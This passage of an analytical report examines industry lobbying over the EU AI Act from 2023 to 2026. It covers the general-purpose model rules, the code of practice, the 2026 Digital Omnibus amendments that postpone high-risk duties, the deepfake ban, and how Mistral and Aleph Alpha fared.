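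The final rules on documentation are close to Parliament's, and the maximum fine is higher than Parliament proposed. Parliament lost most on risk assessment. It wanted the duty to apply to every foundation model, but the final rules limit it to a systemic-risk tier, which begins at a threshold of computing power. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, only GPT-4 met that threshold in early 2024. Mistral and Aleph Alpha therefore had to document their models but not assess their wider risks.

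Observers disagreed about who had won, largely because they compared the law with different texts. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that the negotiators had "largely exempted" general-purpose AI from the rules. That is an overstatement even compared with Parliament's text, given the duties in the first row of the table. The law professor Philipp Hacker said in Science Media Center (2024) that the three governments' fundamental opposition had very probably failed, which is true if the law is compared with the non-paper.

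### Did lobbying weaken the law?

The law matches some of the companies' detailed requests to the negotiators but not others. Microsoft wanted to remove the independent experts, and the law does not require them. The US government had also asked, in a non-paper of August 2023, for experts who were only "sufficiently" independent. Google and Microsoft wanted no disclosure of copyrighted training material, but the law requires a summary of all training content. Microsoft wanted transparency duties for images, audio and video only, but the law also covers chatbots and some AI-written text. Google, Microsoft and Meta objected to reporting environmental impact. The law requires developers to document their models' energy use, but it leaves out the duty to reduce it that Parliament had proposed.

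The companies did better on high-risk systems. The Commission's first draft treated every system on its list of sensitive uses as high-risk. Uber complained to the Commission that this covered all AI used in employment, and many other firms wanted to assess the risk themselves. Parliament then let providers notify the authorities that their system posed no significant risk. In October 2023 the negotiators agreed on a filter that relied on the provider's own assessment, although Parliament's legal service had warned that it left companies wide discretion. The document that netzpolitik.org published still requires a provider that considers its system exempt to register it in an EU database.

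The non-paper can explain at most part of the final rules on foundation models. Negotiators were already discussing tiers in October, so the idea of reserving the strictest duties for the largest models did not come from the three governments. The negotiators' October scheme also required vetting by independent auditors for the top tier, which the final law does not. The governments' pressure in November may be why Parliament lost that requirement, but Microsoft had been asking for a similar change for months, and the negotiators' reasons are not on record.

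Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that the two start-ups "tipped the scales" also depends on what the governments would have done without them. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's commentary, likewise attributes the three governments' U-turn to pressure from domestic AI companies. The best support for this view is France, which proposed duties for the makers of general-purpose AI while chairing the Council in 2022 and turned against such duties after Mistral's founding. But the chair has to look for compromises, so the 2022 proposal may not have reflected France's own preference. ChatGPT had also been released in the meantime, which gave the government a new reason to want a French competitor.

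The evidence for Germany is weaker. Some member states had wanted to leave general-purpose AI out of the law in 2022, before Mistral existed, and the CDU/CSU group had called for more room for innovation that September. In April 2023, two months before the first of Aleph Alpha's 12 counted meetings, an internal memo in Habeck's ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of the wide media coverage. That aim gave the ministry its own reasons to seek out a German AI company, so the meetings do not show which side was seeking out the other. Dated internal drafts of the non-paper would be better evidence, because they could show whether officials had settled on their position before they received Aleph Alpha's papers.

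## 2024 to 2026: lobbying after the law was passed

The AI Act lists what developers of general-purpose models must document and test, but it leaves the method to a code of practice. Once the law was final, companies took their objections to the experts drafting the code. From mid-2025 they also pressed the Commission to reopen the law. The Commission did so that November with the Digital Omnibus, a package to loosen several EU digital laws.

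### The code of practice

The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025. Nearly a thousand participants could comment, including AI companies and authors' associations.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that model developers, including the largest American companies, had privileged access to the experts through their own workshops. Most other participants attended large online meetings, where they typed questions into an app and voted on each other's questions.

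The difference in treatment had a basis in Article 56 of the AI Act, which lets the AI Office invite model providers to help draw up the code and gives civil society, academics and other businesses a supporting role. The Commission also had a practical reason to listen to developers, because a voluntary code that none of them signed would have been useless.

Because the code was voluntary, unlike a law, developers could threaten not to sign it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft requirements "unworkable" in February 2025, and Meta said it would not sign the code in that form.

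Developers won a concession on discrimination. Early drafts of the code required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the March 2025 draft made this optional. The final code names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they decide for themselves which of these matter for their model.

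They got less of what they wanted on outside testing. The law had left the use of independent experts optional, but the code brought them back for models with systemic risk. Signatories must let qualified outsiders test such a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for a suitable tester and find none.

Kaplan announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still obey the law and show by other means that it does. The other companies' signatures make it hard to argue that nobody could meet the requirements. However, a small developer took on much less by signing, because the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

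### The request for a two-year pause

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson ruled out a pause the next day. But on 19 November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties after all, according to the law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

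The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, gives the official reasons in its preamble. The technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were late. According to the preamble, this made compliance more burdensome than expected and threatened the start of the high-risk duties. Parliament's press release of 16 June 2026 describes the aim as helping companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions.

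The missing standards were a real problem. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the law. Without a standard, the maker of a program that ranks job applicants would have to decide for itself how accurate the program must be and how to prove it, and an authority could later disagree.

Industry also played a large part in writing those standards. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the European committee responsible for them came from companies or consultancies. Standards committees normally include many company engineers, and the committee's membership alone does not show that anyone delayed the work on purpose.

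### The deal of May 2026

netzpolitik.org reported the political agreement on the day it was announced. Glismann and Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, wrote that talks had collapsed at the end of April over AI in products that already fall under their own safety laws. Parliament and the Council settled the dispute on the night before the article appeared on 7 May. Parliament approved the result on 16 June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The changes entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

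The negotiators did not simply accept the Commission's proposal:

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Adopted text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties once standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties once standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
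| Machinery | High-risk duties apply directly | No change | Similar duties under the machinery law, due by 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage training | Companies support training, with no guaranteed level |
| Systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk class | Provider registers them | No registration | Provider registers them with less information |
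| Tools for sexualised deepfakes | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

Glismann and Köver gave both new dates for high-risk systems correctly. The postponement also gives vendors sixteen more months to qualify for an exception. A system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The 2024 law contained a similar exception, and the adopted text extends it to new copies of the same model. A vendor that starts selling a CV-ranking program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

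#### Machinery and other products

The European consumer organisation BEUC predicted in netzpolitik.org's coverage that protection would weaken because machinery would drop out of AI supervision. This is only partly right. Most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to machinery, but the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery law, with a "consistent" level of protection. The risk is that the Commission misses its deadline of 2 August 2028, because the AI Act's own high-risk requirements would not apply in the meantime.

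For other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing safety laws make duties in the AI Act unnecessary. According to Glismann and Köver, this apparently lets the Commission remove further systems from the law without a new legislative procedure, and gives it a back door for deregulation. Under the final wording, however, the Commission may limit particular duties only where another law offers equal or better protection, and Parliament or the Council can block its decision. But the duties it can limit include risk management, data quality and human oversight, so a generous reading of "equivalent" could still remove much of what the AI Act requires.

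The definition of a safety component also became narrower. An AI system that only improves a machine's performance or convenience no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger someone. This may exempt many manufacturers from the high-risk duties altogether.

#### Registration and staff training

The article was right that providers must still register systems they consider exempt. But the negotiators deleted two items from the entry: the provider's short summary of why it thinks the system is exempt, and the list of countries where the system is on sale. The provider must still keep its full assessment and give it to an authority on request. Outsiders will see that a company has claimed an exemption and on which legal condition, but not its reasoning. Since the exemption rests on the provider's own judgement, journalists and campaign groups lose a useful way to check it.

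Companies had complained that the duty to train staff was too strict for small firms. The new version requires companies only to take measures that support their employees' knowledge of AI. They do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A short course would probably be enough in many offices.

#### Sexualised deepfakes

The new ban followed a scandal at the start of 2026, when, according to Glismann and Köver, users of the chatbot Grok made millions of sexualised deepfakes within days without the consent of the people shown. Parliament backed a ban in late March, and the final version also covers material showing child sexual abuse.

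A provider breaks the ban if it sells a tool made for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result of using its system and it has not taken reasonable precautions. The second rule matters most for general chatbots and image generators, whose makers can defend themselves by pointing to their filters. Users are liable only if they set out to make the material.

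Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance told netzpolitik.org that limiting the ban to "identifiable" people could create loopholes. The negotiators kept that limit for adults. They also restricted the ban to realistic depictions, so it does not cover a cartoon of a real person.

### What the companies got

In July 2025, companies had asked for a delay of twenty-four months. They received sixteen months for high-risk uses and twelve for products, but no delay to the duties for general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025. Providers of image, audio and text generators already on the market got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output as artificial. *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* (Bergt, 2026), in the Berlin newspaper taz, covered the marking rules just before they took effect for new systems.

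The changes to paperwork helped smaller companies most. Firms that are too big to meet the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, but are not yet large, may now use simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems and face lower maximum fines. This partly addresses start-ups' 2023 complaint about facing the same duties as Google.

One change went against the large model developers, which had wanted to decide how much help to give their customers. The 2024 law already required suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider of a high-risk system needs. The 2026 amendments explicitly include AI models in this rule and allow fines for breaking it. A small vendor of a CV-ranking program thus has a stronger claim to help from the lab whose model it uses. A separate duty to cooperate applies when a customer turns an ordinary system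 into a high-risk one. This duty is weaker, because the original provider can avoid it by stating that its system is not to be used that way.

Meta gained some protection from a technical amendment. Under the 2024 law, the Commission could formally approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" in the EU, which might have extended the code's effect to companies that had not signed it. Legislators removed this power, explaining in the preamble that such codes have limited legal effect and do not need formal approval.

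Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that companies still found the wider deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. The legal scholar Raposo, who considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She is right that most of the requirements remain, and they will take effect in 2027 and 2028. But the narrower safety definition, the machinery rules and the exception for systems already on sale will still apply after the postponement ends.

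It is harder to say how much of this came from lobbying. The postponement matches a public request, and the Commission changed its position within five months of rejecting that request. The late standards could also explain the change, but they were already late when the Commission rejected the request. The machinery rules were not in the Commission's proposal, so Parliament or the governments added them. Germany has the EU's largest machine-building industry and an obvious interest in these rules, but that does not show who asked for them.

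### netzpolitik.org's later coverage

After May, netzpolitik.org turned to the other half of the package. *Digitaler Omnibus*, its index page on the subject, lists seven later articles up to 17 November 2026, none of them about the changes to the AI Act. The related subjects at the top of the page include data protection, with 23 articles, and the AI Act, with nine. In the separate dispute over the other half, Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that the member states had agreed to make personal data easier to use for AI training, and Duffy describes a campaign by large technology companies with German and Irish support.

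Netzpolitik.org covered the May compromise, but its index lists no follow-up comparing it with the law published in July. The May article reports the main dates and the ban but does not explain how the exception for older systems works or what was removed from the register.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha in Berlin

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each country needs a law to establish who enforces it. Germany's bill gives the leading role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy. Both European start-ups that fought the rules on foundation models in 2023 have declared an interest in the German legislation.

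Mistral filed its entry in the German lobby register on 11 August 2026. Its *Nationale Umsetzung AI Act* (2026) asks in a single sentence for implementation with little bureaucracy and room for innovation, and the entry names the government's bill. Aleph Alpha's *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* (2024) is more specific. It asks for uniform rules across the EU, clarity on which authorities will supervise companies, and German involvement in the Commission's guidelines on the law. The company first filed it in June 2024, and the current version dates from 31 July 2026.

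These requests are mild compared with the companies' position in 2023, when they opposed binding rules on the models themselves. A national law cannot change those rules, so the companies had little more to ask for in Berlin. The German authorities have also had less power over Mistral since July 2026, when the omnibus gave the AI Office in Brussels sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would include Mistral's chatbot. The German law matters more for businesses that build high-risk products on someone else's model, and both companies want these businesses as customers. The entries do not show which officials the companies met or what they said.

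### Cohere and the case for a European competitor

Aleph Alpha agreed in 2026 to merge with Cohere, a larger Canadian developer of language models that had also signed the code of practice. By then, Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to compete with the largest models and turned to software that helps companies and authorities use AI, including models made by others. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg in September 2024 that a European language model was not enough to sustain a business.

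This weakens the argument behind the three governments' 2023 non-paper, that lighter rules would give European developers time to become competitors. Aleph Alpha was not subject to the strictest duties, and it changed course eleven months before even the basic duties for general-purpose models took effect. Compliance costs can hardly have been the main reason, although the prospect of regulation may have put off some investors. The company lacked the money and customers to keep up with far richer rivals, and an exemption from safety testing would not have provided them.

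The merger also shows a difficulty in using regulation to protect a national company. The lighter rules apply to any developer below the threshold, wherever it is based, and do not require its owners to keep it European. Supporters of the 2023 position can reply that a Canadian-German company still gives European customers an alternative to American suppliers, but that argument for competition would have justified helping Cohere in 2023 as much as helping Aleph Alpha.

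Mistral is the better example for their side. It remained independent and raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. The lighter rules may have helped, but Mistral also had French political support and investors willing to pay for ever larger models. The exemption would not protect it indefinitely, because a developer enters the strictest tier once it trains a large enough model, so Mistral will share more of the American labs' duties as it competes with them more successfully.
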